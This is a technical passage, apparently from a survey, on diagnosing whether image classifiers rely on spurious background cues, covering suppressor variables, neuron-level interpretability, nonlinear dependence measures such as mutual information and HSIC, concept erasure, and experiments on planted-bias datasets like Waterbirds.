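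Pearson correlation came second to the pattern and varied more from dataset to dataset. In the upper left corner, the distractor increases the variance of the pixels, which lowers their correlation with the class but not their covariance with it. We can learn little about reliance from this good result, because a pixel counts as important in the benchmark if it is associated with the class, so a method based on association was bound to do well.

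The weakness of the other methods is not peculiar to those images. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a case with two features. The first contains the class plus noise with standard deviation s₁, and the second contains only noise with standard deviation s₂. If the two noises have correlation c, the best linear classifier weights the features in the ratio

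$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

With c = 0.9 and s₁ three times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times as large as that of the only informative feature. Permutation importance, LIME, counterfactual explanations and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, all give the suppressor a nonzero score, while the activation pattern gives it exactly zero. The proofs assume a linear model and a suppressor unrelated to the class, but Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be completely unrelated to it.

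The class correlation in the diagnostic is close to an activation pattern. Rescaling aⱼ by the two standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation between dimension j and the model's output, whereas the diagnostic uses the true label. Gjølbye and colleagues object to using the true label in their own method because it would explain the task and not the model. The objection applies here too, since two heads that share a representation have the same class correlations even if they make different errors. But correlating with the output instead would still not measure how much the model uses a dimension. If the example had a third dimension equal to y with a weight of zero, its pattern value would be 1, the same as that of z₁.

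### Should an important feature be informative or influential?

These results bear on a dispute over what it means to call a feature important. On one side, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, propose a formal requirement called the statistical association property, under which a method may give a feature nonzero importance only if the feature and the target are statistically dependent. They argue that people assume this dependence when they read explanations, whether or not the method justifies it. A radiologist who sees a patch of tissue highlighted will take it for a sign of cancer, and a scientist looking for new disease genes will follow up the features with high scores. In photographs, lighting and weather could easily act as suppressors, so people who read explanations this way would often be misled.

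The opposing view is that an explanation of a model should describe the model. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, required that a feature get zero importance if the network's function does not depend on it, and some importance if two inputs that differ only in that feature receive different predictions. By this standard the suppressor z₂ is important, since changing z₂ alone changes the output. The activation pattern fails the standard because it gives importance to features whose weight is zero.

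Haufe and colleagues accept that no single score can serve every purpose. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which features the model uses, and a feature's association with the target doesn't show that. They reply that a model's use of a feature can be harmless. In a hiring model, for example, the weight on a protected attribute such as sex may exploit the attribute or remove its traces from other inputs. Haufe and colleagues also point out that deleting the suppressor from a model equivalent to z₁ − z₂ inevitably lowers accuracy. Tests that evaluate an explanation by deleting the features it highlights would therefore confirm that the suppressor matters.

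Influence is the more useful notion for deciding which spurious features to delete, because it concerns the effect of changing one dimension. However, it does not show whether the model relies on the background. Changing the background in the image changes z₁ and z₂ together and leaves the output the same. Changing z₂ alone changes the output, but it produces values that the same bird on the other background would never give. A model can therefore depend on a dimension that encodes the background without depending on the background itself.

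### Many weak correlations

Reliance can also come from dimensions that all look harmless. Take 400 dimensions, each equal to 0.1b plus independent noise of variance 1. Each has a correlation with the background of 0.1/√1.01, or about 0.10. Averaging them leaves the signal at 0.1 but reduces the variance of the noise to 1/400. The correlation of the average with the background is

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.1^2+1/400}}\approx 0.89$$

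Suppose the head gives each of these 400 dimensions a weight of 0.05. Changing b from −1 to +1 raises each dimension by 0.2 on average and the score by 400 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 4, while the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 1. The head therefore relies heavily on b, but deleting any one of the dimensions would reduce b's effect on the score by only 0.25%.

With 200 images and a Bonferroni correction for 2,048 dimensions, the threshold was about 0.29, and on average only about one of these 400 dimensions would pass it. Counting the dimensions that exceed the uncorrected threshold of 0.14 is more sensitive here than looking for outliers, because about 110 of the 400 would exceed it, compared with 20 if none were related to the background. A linear probe combines the evidence more efficiently than counting does, provided there are enough images to train it.

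The gain from averaging depends on the noise being independent. If every pair of dimensions had a noise correlation of 0.1, the average would correlate with the background at only 0.30. The weights also matter. If half the weights were 0.05 and half were −0.05, the shifts would cancel and the score would not depend on the background, even though a probe could still predict the background from the representation.

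### The choice of axes

Whether a representation encodes the background in one dimension or in hundreds depends partly on the axes used to describe it. Let R be a rotation matrix, replace the representation φ by Rφ and the weights w by Rw. The score does not change, because RᵀR is the identity matrix:

$$(Rw)^{\top}(R\phi)=w^{\top}R^{\top}R\,\phi=w^{\top}\phi$$

A linear classifier refitted on the rotated features makes the same predictions as before if its training either has no penalty on the weights or penalises the sum of their squares, which a rotation preserves. (A penalty on their absolute values depends on the axes.) Δ also stays the same, but the correlations of the individual dimensions change.

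On a balanced sample, a pure core feature, y + noise, has a correlation of 0.71 with the class and 0 with the bias. For a pure spurious feature, b + noise, these values are swapped. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees replaces the two features with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, and all four correlations then have an absolute value of 0.5. In the diagnostic plot, the two points move from near the axes to the diagonal. A head that used only the core feature now uses both dimensions equally, but its output is as independent of the background as before.

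Rotation can also combine weak background signals from many dimensions into one. Suppose the first new axis is the sum of the 400 weak dimensions divided by 20. This dimension equals 2b plus noise of variance 1, so its correlation with the background is 0.89, and the other 399 new dimensions have no relation to the background. Rotating the features of a network trained on Waterbirds in the same way could show how much its plot changes.

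### Reasons to trust the network's own axes

The rotation argument relies on all axes being equivalent, which is true for the linear head but not for the layers before it. Most networks apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. A common one, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but rotating the vector counterclockwise by 45 degrees, applying the ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating the features before a ReLU therefore changes what the network computes. In a ResNet-50, the features that reach the head have passed through a ReLU and been averaged over the image, so their axes are not arbitrary. The network may benefit from aligning features with neurons, but this alignment is not guaranteed.

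Evidence on whether networks align features with individual neurons has shifted in 2026. The usual view was that neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that each helps represent several unrelated things. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and so has to pack them together. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave evidence against this view, finding that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as the latents of sparse autoencoders do. In August, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still assumed that each neuron contributes to multiple features, depending on context.

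In October, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that roughly 90% of these "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing.

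Cammarata helped establish the older view by studying InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer contained almost no interpretable neurons. When Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If this holds for the networks people use on Waterbirds, single dimensions are a sensible place to look for a background feature. However, an interpretable neuron can still produce a confusing correlation. One neuron in the original network became famous for responding to both cats and cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, explains that Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape that both have in common. Such a neuron would still seem to represent two unrelated things if it were correlated with labels for "cat" and "car".

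In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a language model's output as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about password cracking and to one about the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the name "John", which is shared by the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the evangelist. The correlation diagnostic uses only activations, so it would not show this shared output. The diagnostic also needs a neuron to represent the same concept across the whole sample, and the 1% figure covers only concepts contributed at the same time. A neuron could represent water in one image and a bird's bill in another, and its correlations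 would combine the two even if it never represented both at once.

Even if individual neurons are clean, many of them may each encode part of the same attribute. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts. In their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons chosen to detect harmful text usually do so less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is expected if a single neuron carries only some of the available information.

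Researchers also disagree about how many neurons a prediction needs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 to about 286,000 in the largest. These counts are for whole predictions, so they do not measure how many neurons encode any one attribute, but they are large enough for many weak contributions to add up. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

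There is also some contrary evidence from image classifiers. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, with its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. The principal components explained the network more completely and were easier for people to interpret, because the representation was spread over many neurons. AlexNet predates the architectural improvements that Cammarata credits, so the two results may be compatible.

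The case for examining single dimensions is weaker in a vision transformer than in a ResNet, because the transformer's head reads from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. No ReLU or similar function acts on the coordinates of that vector one by one. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to share dimensions in the residual stream but not in the neurons inside the layers.

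## Dependence that linear correlation misses

When the bias attribute has two values, such as land and water backgrounds, its correlation with a dimension is zero exactly when the dimension has the same average over both, even if its values differ in other ways. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that if this is true of every dimension, no linear predictor of the background has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction, including squared error and the logistic loss. The converse is also true. A linear probe trained in the usual way therefore won't detect the background in such a representation, but a nonlinear probe may, and the background can still affect the model's predictions.

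### Equal averages, unequal spread

Suppose a dimension z is normally distributed with mean 0 on each background, but its standard deviation is 1 over land and 3 over water. Its correlation with the background is zero. Suppose also that the classification head computes y + z, where y is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and predicts waterbird when the sum is positive and landbird when it is negative. The model makes a mistake when z has the opposite sign from y and a magnitude greater than 1, which happens for 16% of birds over land and 37% over water.

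Moving a bird from land to water more than doubles the chance of an error, so the predictions depend on the background. But Δ, the average shift in the score, is zero, and so is the correlation between the score and the background. Comparing the groups' error rates would reveal this dependence.

If z were a separate dimension, a least-squares head would give it no weight, because z does not covary with the class. If the network outputs y + z as a single dimension, the head cannot avoid the noise. A linear head also cannot do much with z as a sign of water. The rule "water if z is above 1.57" classifies 62% of images correctly on a balanced sample, but logistic regression would not find it, because a constant prediction minimizes its loss. The rule "water if z is above 1.57 or below −1.57" is correct for 74%, and later layers could implement it, because two ReLU units can compute the absolute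 value of z.

The absolute value of z has a correlation of 0.51 with the background, so the diagnostic can also correlate each dimension's absolute deviation from its average with b, which takes little compute. Even a single ReLU applied to z would produce a correlation of 0.29. The dimensions before the head of a ResNet-50 have already passed through a ReLU, which will usually have turned a difference in spread into a difference in averages. The residual stream of a vision transformer does not pass through a ReLU, so a difference in spread there may not appear in the averages.

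### A background that only pairs of dimensions reveal

Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent dimensions, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the background is water when they have the same sign and land when their signs differ. Neither dimension alone gives any information about the background, although together they determine it exactly. Even a measure that detects every kind of dependence would therefore find nothing if applied to one dimension at a time.

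No weighted sum of z₁ and z₂ has a higher average over water than over land, but z₁ + z₂ has a variance of 3.27 over water and 0.73 over land. With the score y + z₁ + z₂, the model would misclassify 36% of birds over water and 12% over land. A linear head could not identify the background from z₁ and z₂, but a nonlinear layer could, because |z₁ + z₂| − |z₁ − z₂|, which four ReLU units can compute, is positive exactly when z₁ and z₂ have the same sign. If water is correlated with waterbirds in the training data, later layers could learn the shortcut even when every dimension of the representation has zero correlation with the bias attribute.

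Correlating the product of every two dimensions with b could reveal such pairs, and would give 0.64 here. But 2,048 dimensions form about 2.1 million pairs, so with 200 images the Bonferroni threshold would rise from 0.29 to about 0.38. Testing combinations of three dimensions would require 1.4 billion correlations.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an even harder case. Adapted to birds, it is a dimension equal to y × b, where the class label y and the background label b are coded as ±1 and the sample is balanced. This dimension is independent of the background overall, but it equals b among waterbirds and −b among landbirds. Only an analysis that takes class into account, such as one within each class, would find the link.

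He and colleagues also measured how much nonlinear information real representations contain. They computed representations of CelebA photographs with four pretrained image models, then applied LEACE, which makes the smallest change that brings every dimension's covariance with an attribute to zero. They did this for 85 pairings of a task with an attribute to hide. On new photographs, linear probes recovered the attribute with an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the image model, while small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. (AUROC is the probability that an image with the attribute gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance.) *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) likewise warns that linear erasure protects only against linear probes.

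These representations had zero correlations because the correlations had been removed. In an ordinary network, an attribute that a nonlinear probe can predict this well would normally also correlate linearly with some feature dimensions, and the diagnostic would probably flag it. The experiment shows that low correlations do not prove a representation is free of the attribute, but it does not show that such cases are common in practice.

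On skewed data, zero correlation between the feature dimensions and a bias attribute can be a warning. He and colleagues prove that if the class and the attribute are correlated, and every dimension has zero overall covariance with the attribute, then either the class averages coincide or some dimension covaries with the attribute within a class, because the within-class part has to cancel the class label's contribution. They tested this on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the class and a chest tube, used to treat it, as the attribute. After LEACE, the best attack that used only the representation detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.804. This was below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would give, but among patients with the same diagnosis the AUROC was still 0.771.

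### When correlation misses the core feature

Linear correlation with the class label can miss dependence in the same way. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies inputs of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The class is y = −x₁x₂, which is positive when the first two numbers differ (the "exclusive or", or XOR). The third number, x₃, is a shortcut that equals y in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are random noise.

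The shortcut's correlation with the class is 1 − 2λ, where λ is the fraction of examples that conflict with the shortcut, so it is 0.8 when λ is 0.1. Both x₁ and x₂, the two numbers that define the class, have zero correlation with the class and with the shortcut. On the diagnostic plot, they would sit at the origin with the noise.

LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network by stochastic gradient descent, with fresh examples at every step. Their theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows, and it restricts the learning rate, width, batch size and initial weights. Under these conditions, after about as many steps as a network would need to learn XOR without a shortcut, its accuracy is, with probability at least 1 − d⁻ᶜ,

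$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shortcut agrees}}\ge 1-d^{-C},\qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shortcut conflicts}}\le d^{-C}$$

for some large constant C. In high dimensions, the network is almost always right when the shortcut agrees with the class and almost always wrong when it does not.

This happens because x₃ correlates with the class on its own, so its weight gets a consistent gradient from the start. The weights on x₁ and x₂ help only in combination, and their initial gradient is smaller by a factor of about √d. Once the network classifies most examples confidently from x₃, those examples contribute almost no gradient, and the XOR signal stops growing.

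The condition on λ means that conflicting examples become vanishingly rare. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough λ, the network did eventually learn XOR. Some neurons then carried the core signal and others the shortcut, which never disappeared. For a simplified model of one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the rate at which the core signal grows:

$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

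This gives 0.40 when 10% of the examples conflict and 0.09 when 1% do, so the core signal would take more than four times as long to overtake the shortcut.

The meaning of a low class correlation depends on the layer. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a class correlation of 0.58, although neither input correlates with the class. A low class correlation in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that core information is missing. It is more worrying in the last layer, because the linear head can only combine features linearly. Retraining the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, works only if the network has already learned the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that theory has not yet justified this assumption, and it would probably fail in the setting of their theorem.

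### Measures that are zero only under independence

*Mutual information* is the average logarithm of how much more often two values occur together than they would if they were independent:

$$I(z;b)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z,b)}{p(z)\,p(b)}\right]$$

For the dimension with unequal spread, the mutual information between z and the background is 0.27 bits on a balanced sample, where 1 bit would identify the background with certainty. The simplest way to estimate mutual information is to sort the values of z into bins and count the images of each background in each bin. With ten bins and 200 images, this estimate would be about 0.03 bits on average even for an unrelated dimension, which is about the true mutual information of a dimension with a correlation of 0.2.

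Binning is hopeless for a whole representation, since ten bins per dimension would give 10²⁰⁴⁸ cells. A common alternative is MINE, the mutual information neural estimator. It trains a network T to give high values to real pairs of representation and label and low values to shuffled pairs, using the formula

$$I(\phi;b)=\sup_T\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{T}\right]$$

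Any particular network T gives a lower bound on the mutual information, so an undertrained network understates the dependence. On a small sample, T can also memorise the pairs and overstate the dependence. *Information-Theoretic Bias Assessment Of Learned Representations Of Pretrained Face Recognition* (Li and Abd-Almageed, 2021) divides the estimate by the entropy of the attribute to get a score between 0 and 1. For sex in a CelebA model, the score was 0.954, and it fell only to 0.829 in the best of four debiased versions. The score varied less across 50 random seeds than distance correlation did. Some experiments with planted biases track mutual information throughout training.

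*Distance correlation*, which Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov introduced in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2007), needs no extra network. One computes the distance between every two images' representations and between their labels. From each table of distances one subtracts the row and column averages and adds back the overall average. If A and B are the resulting tables, then

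$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(\phi,b)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij},\qquad \mathrm{dCor}^2(\phi,b)=\frac{\mathrm{dCov}^2(\phi,b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{dCov}^2(\phi,\phi)\,\mathrm{dCov}^2(b,b)}}$$

The true distance correlation lies between 0 and 1 and is zero only when the variables are independent. Its simple estimate tends to be above zero even for unrelated data, so a comparison with estimates from shuffled labels is needed. The number of pairwise distances grows with the square of the sample size, reaching about 12.5 million for 5,000 images.

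*HSIC*, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, replaces distances with similarities. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain it as a search for a smooth function of the representation and a smooth function of the attribute that covary. HSIC adds up the squared strengths of all such links. The usual estimate is

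$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH)$$

where K and L contain the similarities between images and between labels, and H subtracts averages. The smoothness requirement is essential, because in any finite sample a jagged enough function will appear to covary with an unrelated attribute. The result therefore depends on the similarity function, including how quickly similarity falls with distance.

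Distance correlation and HSIC both have trouble detecting nonlinear dependence in representations with many dimensions. *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proves that, with many dimensions and few samples, distance covariance and HSIC become roughly proportional to the sum of the squared covariances between individual dimensions. This happens because nearly all pairs of points are about equally far apart in many dimensions, and the small differences that remain reflect little except linear dependence. The proof assumes that both vectors are long, but the argument seems to extend to a two-valued attribute, where the distance between labels already equals the squared distance. With 2,048 dimensions and 200 images, distance correlation may therefore add little to the ordinary correlations.

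Zhu and colleagues recommend computing the measure for each dimension and summing the results. The sum would detect unequal spread, as would the Wasserstein distance used in one method for variational autoencoders, but the sum would miss a background that only pairs of dimensions reveal. Joint tests do not easily solve this problem. In *Testing mutual independence in high dimension via distance covariance* (2016), a joint version of HSIC detected dependence in pairwise independent data with few dimensions, but had very little power with 72 dimensions and 200 samples.

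All of these measures also need a balanced sample, or an analysis within each class, just as the Pearson correlation does.

### Training a network to remove the dependence

An early attempt to get more out of correlation was BR-Net, which Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*, built from three networks. One computes the features F, another predicts the class from them, and a third produces a guess b̂ of the bias attribute. Training solves

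$$\min_{\text{features, classifier}}\;\max_{\text{bias predictor}}\;L_{\text{class}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{corr}^2(b,\hat b)$$

The bias predictor is trained to increase the squared correlation between its output and the attribute, while the feature network is trained to reduce it and still allow accurate classification. Earlier methods trained the feature network to increase the predictor's squared error. That error has no upper limit, and shifting all the outputs by a constant can increase it without removing any correlation. The squared correlation stays between 0 and 1 and does not change under such shifts.

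Adeli and colleagues justify the method with a theorem about *mean independence*, which holds when the average of b is the same whatever the features are:

$$\mathbb{E}[b\mid F]=\mathbb{E}[b]\;\iff\;\mathrm{Cov}(b,g(F))=0\ \text{ for every function } g$$

If the average of b given F is constant, no function of F can covary with b. The converse also holds. The average of b given F is itself a function of F, and its covariance with b equals its own variance. If that covariance is zero, the average must be constant. For a two-valued attribute, mean independence is equivalent to full independence, because the average of b given F determines the probability of each value. For age, the spread could still vary with the features even if the average does not.

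Zero correlation therefore implies this kind of independence if the correlation is zero for every function of the features. In the examples above, the functions z² and z₁z₂ covary with the background. But a real bias predictor can represent only some functions. BR-Net's predictor had a single hidden layer, so a low correlation might mean only that this small network failed to find the dependence. Akbari and colleagues tested several earlier methods for removing attributes from a language model's representations, including an adversarial one. After the best of these methods, nonlinear probes still predicted the attribute 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

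Adeli and colleagues tested BR-Net on brain scans of 122 people with HIV and 223 without. The patients were older on average, and HIV itself accelerates brain ageing, so the adversarial training used only the group without HIV. Balanced accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.2%, and the squared distance correlation between features and age fell from 0.21 to 0.05. A model trained to predict both age and HIV status also reached 74.2%, but its squared distance correlation with age was 0.47, about nine times as high as BR-Net's. On 1,253 photographs of politicians, with gender as the class and skin shade as the attribute, BR-Net raised the balanced accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 90.7% to 94.1%, but the squared distance correlation fell only from 0.29 to 0.23.

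Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024) compared several approaches on two tasks in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*. One task was to tell low from high digits, with thin or thick writing as the bias attribute. The other was to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the bias attribute. In the training set, 95% of the images followed a fixed pairing of class and attribute, and in a reversed test set 95% had the opposite pairing.

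The networks computed four numbers per image, two for the class and two for the attribute, except that the adversarial network did not divide them this way. A penalty based on either MINE or distance correlation discouraged dependence between the two pairs. The rebalanced network had no penalty but saw rare combinations of class and attribute more often. Müller and colleagues then tested how well a nearest-neighbour classifier could predict the attribute from the numbers meant for the class, where chance accuracy is 50%.

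| Training method | Digits: accuracy, reversed test | Writing style readable | Effusion: AUROC, reversed test | Sex readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3% | 69.8% | 0.458 | 76.5% |
| Rebalanced | 88.4% | 70.6% | 0.798 | 64.0% |
| MINE | 94.2% | 48.9% | 0.877 | 56.4% |
| Distance correlation | 87.1% | 57.8% | 0.534 | 75.7% |
| Adversarial | 89.7% | 55.3% | 0.674 | 67.6% |

MINE did best on both tasks but took much longer to train, because its estimator processed many batches for every update of the main network. Distance correlation barely helped on the X-rays. The problem with long representations cannot explain this, because each part had only two dimensions. The benchmark used the measures as training penalties, so a poor result may reflect difficult optimisation and does not show that distance correlation detects attributes poorly in a finished network.

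### A better measure of encoding

The digit results also show that a model can rely less on a bias attribute while encoding it just as strongly. After rebalancing, the writing style was as easy to read from the features as after ordinary training, yet accuracy on the reversed test set was nine points higher. The distance-correlation penalty made the style harder to read but raised accuracy slightly less. Similarly, in Adeli and colleagues' face experiment, a ResNet-50 trained with a penalty on the correlation between skin shade and the model's output had the same squared distance correlation between features and shade as the ordinary network, 0.29. But the average gap in true positive rates between shades fell from 11.2 to 4.7 percentage points.

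Like the Pearson correlation, mutual information, distance correlation and HSIC between a representation and an attribute do not depend on the head's weights. A suppressor that equals b has the highest possible mutual information with b even when the head uses it only to cancel the background. In the last layer, a more sensitive measure can even be a worse indicator of reliance, because it includes information that a linear head cannot use as a shortcut.

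The same measures are more informative about reliance when applied to the model's score within each class of a balanced sample. The score is a single number, which avoids the difficulties with long representations, and distance correlation would detect the unequal error rates that Δ misses.

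## Experiments on datasets with a known, planted bias

Researchers who plant a shortcut in the training data know what the cue is and can often remove or replace it. They can then compare what the feature dimensions encode with how the model behaves when the cue changes. Most such experiments have measured encoding by means other than Pearson correlation, but their results show what to expect of single dimensions and how closely a model's encoding of a cue is related to its reliance on that cue.

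### Keeping the neurons that respond to the bird

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tried to remove background information from image representations by deleting individual neurons. They took three models pretrained on large, general image collections and, without fine-tuning them, computed representations of the Waterbirds images. They then trained a linear classifier on each model's representations, using the skewed training set.

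To decide which neurons to keep, they outlined the bird in every training image with a segmentation model. They also applied integrated gradients, which divides a neuron's activation among the pixels of the image. If aᵢⱼ(p) is the amount that pixel p contributes to neuron j in image i, the neuron's score is

$$s_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\operatorname*{mean}_{p\,\in\,\text{bird}}|a_{ij}(p)|-\operatorname*{mean}_{p\,\in\,\text{background}}|a_{ij}(p)|\right)$$

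A high score means that the neuron responds mainly to the bird.

This score measures where in the image a neuron gets its signal, whereas a bias correlation measures whether the neuron's value differs between water and land. If water and land were equally bright, a neuron that responds to background brightness would still get a low score, but its bias correlation would be zero. A neuron that responds only to the bird has a high bias correlation on the skewed Waterbirds training set, but its score would correctly place it on the bird. The score therefore avoids the confounding that makes core features look biased, though it requires an outline of every bird. Unlike a correlation, it also grows with the scale of the neuron. Both measures ignore the head's weights.

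For the ResNet-50, the results were as follows:

| Features given to the linear classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 neurons | 83.1% | 60.2% |
| 100 neurons with the highest scores | 88.0% | 67.7% |
| 300 dimensions with the highest scores after a random rotation | 81.4% | 55.8% |
| Class part of a supervised linear re-encoding | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| 20 principal components of that class part | 93.9% | 81.7% |
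| All 2,048 neurons, classifier trained on balanced backgrounds | 92.3% | 82.9% |

This classifier has no penalty on its weights, so rotation can only hurt it through the selection step. The table compares 100 neurons with 300 rotated dimensions, but Darbinyan and colleagues found that the original neurons did clearly better at every number of selected features they tried up to about 250. The axes of the ResNet-50 are therefore partly aligned with the difference between bird and background. Having fewer features doesn't explain the gain, since the first 20 principal components of the original representation gave only 51.3%.

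The alignment is too weak for deleting neurons to solve the problem. Selecting neurons closed about a third of the gap between 60.2% and the 82.9% achieved by a classifier trained on balanced backgrounds, while the re-encoding closed about 95% of it. The re-encoding came from a linear autoencoder with three parts, which predict the bird type, predict the background, and hold whatever else is needed to reconstruct the representation. A penalty based on HSIC discourages dependence between the bird part and the background part. Each new feature is a weighted sum of the old neurons, so a linear classifier on the new features is still a linear classifier on the original representation. The information about the bird was therefore already available in linear form, but in combinations of neurons rather than in individual ones. Part of the advantage may come from better supervision, because the autoencoder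 learned from background labels on a training set resampled to make all four groups equally common, whereas the neuron scores used only the outlines of the birds.

RegNetY, another convolutional network, behaved much like the ResNet-50. In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, keeping the high-scoring dimensions by contrast lowered worst-group accuracy, and rotation made much less difference. Its scores also varied less across dimensions, which suggests that few dimensions were specific to either the bird or the background. One would expect this of a transformer's residual stream, but the training method could also be responsible.

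The 82.9% limit applies to one way of fitting the classifier, not to ImageNet features in general. Kirichenko and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, and the head they fitted on balanced data reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy. They penalised the head's absolute weights, which favours solutions that use few dimensions. For a network fine-tuned on Waterbirds, omitting this penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7%. This drop may be another sign that useful information is concentrated in some neurons. But with about 500 images for 2,048 dimensions, a penalty that treats all axes alike might also have helped.

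### Mixed and redundant dimensions

If the cue and the object occupy separate parts of the image, one can replace each part and see how a dimension responds. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, did this with Dominoes, a dataset in which each image joins a small photograph to a handwritten digit. The class label is the object in the photograph, and the digit matches it in 95% of the training images. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, replaced either the photograph or the digit with that of another image, and recorded how much each of the 512 feature dimensions changed. The core share of a dimension is

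$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{E_{\text{photo}}}{E_{\text{photo}}+E_{\text{digit}}}\right]\times 100\%$$

where E is the size of the change. A dimension that responds only to the photograph has a core share of 100%, and one that responds only to the digit has 0%.

When the digit was unrelated to the label during training, core shares were close to 100%. When the two were correlated, most dimensions responded substantially to both halves of the image. Much of this mixing comes from averaging each feature map over all positions. Before averaging, individual positions tend to respond almost entirely to either the photograph or the digit, so correlations computed for each position could be more informative than correlations for the averaged dimension. This would not help with Colored MNIST, where the digit and its colour are in the same place. Chew and Wang found no benefit on that dataset from a method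 that weights positions differently.

Labelling such dimensions "core" or "spurious" is risky. *NeuronTune* (2025), which looks for biased dimensions by relating their values to whether the model's predictions are correct, warns that a dimension it identifies as biased may represent more than spurious attributes. Deleting it could also remove information about the class.

A strong planted bias can also make dimensions resemble one another. Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, trained networks on Colored MNIST with increasingly strong pairings of digit and colour, and measured the effective rank of their representations:

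$$\rho=-\sum_k\bar\sigma_k\log\bar\sigma_k$$

Here σ̄ₖ is the kth singular value of the table of representations, divided by the sum of all the singular values. For 256 dimensions, ρ is log 256 (about 5.5) if the variation is spread equally over all directions, and 0 if it lies along only one. The effective rank fell as the pairing of digit and colour grew stronger. Park and colleagues found the same in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on small photographs, where the planted cue was the type of image corruption. At a 99% pairing of digit and colour, the correlations between feature dimensions also formed clearer blocks than in an unbiased network.

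Within such a block, dimensions cannot have very different bias correlations. If two dimensions correlate with each other at r₁₂ and the first correlates with the bias attribute at r₁, the bias correlation of the second is at least

$$r_{12}\,r_1-\sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_1^2)}$$

For r₁₂ = 0.9 and r₁ = 0.8, this gives 0.46. If the representation varied in only one direction, every dimension would be a multiple of the same quantity. All dimensions would then have the same absolute correlation with the class and the same absolute correlation with the bias attribute, so the diagnostic plot would shrink to a single point.

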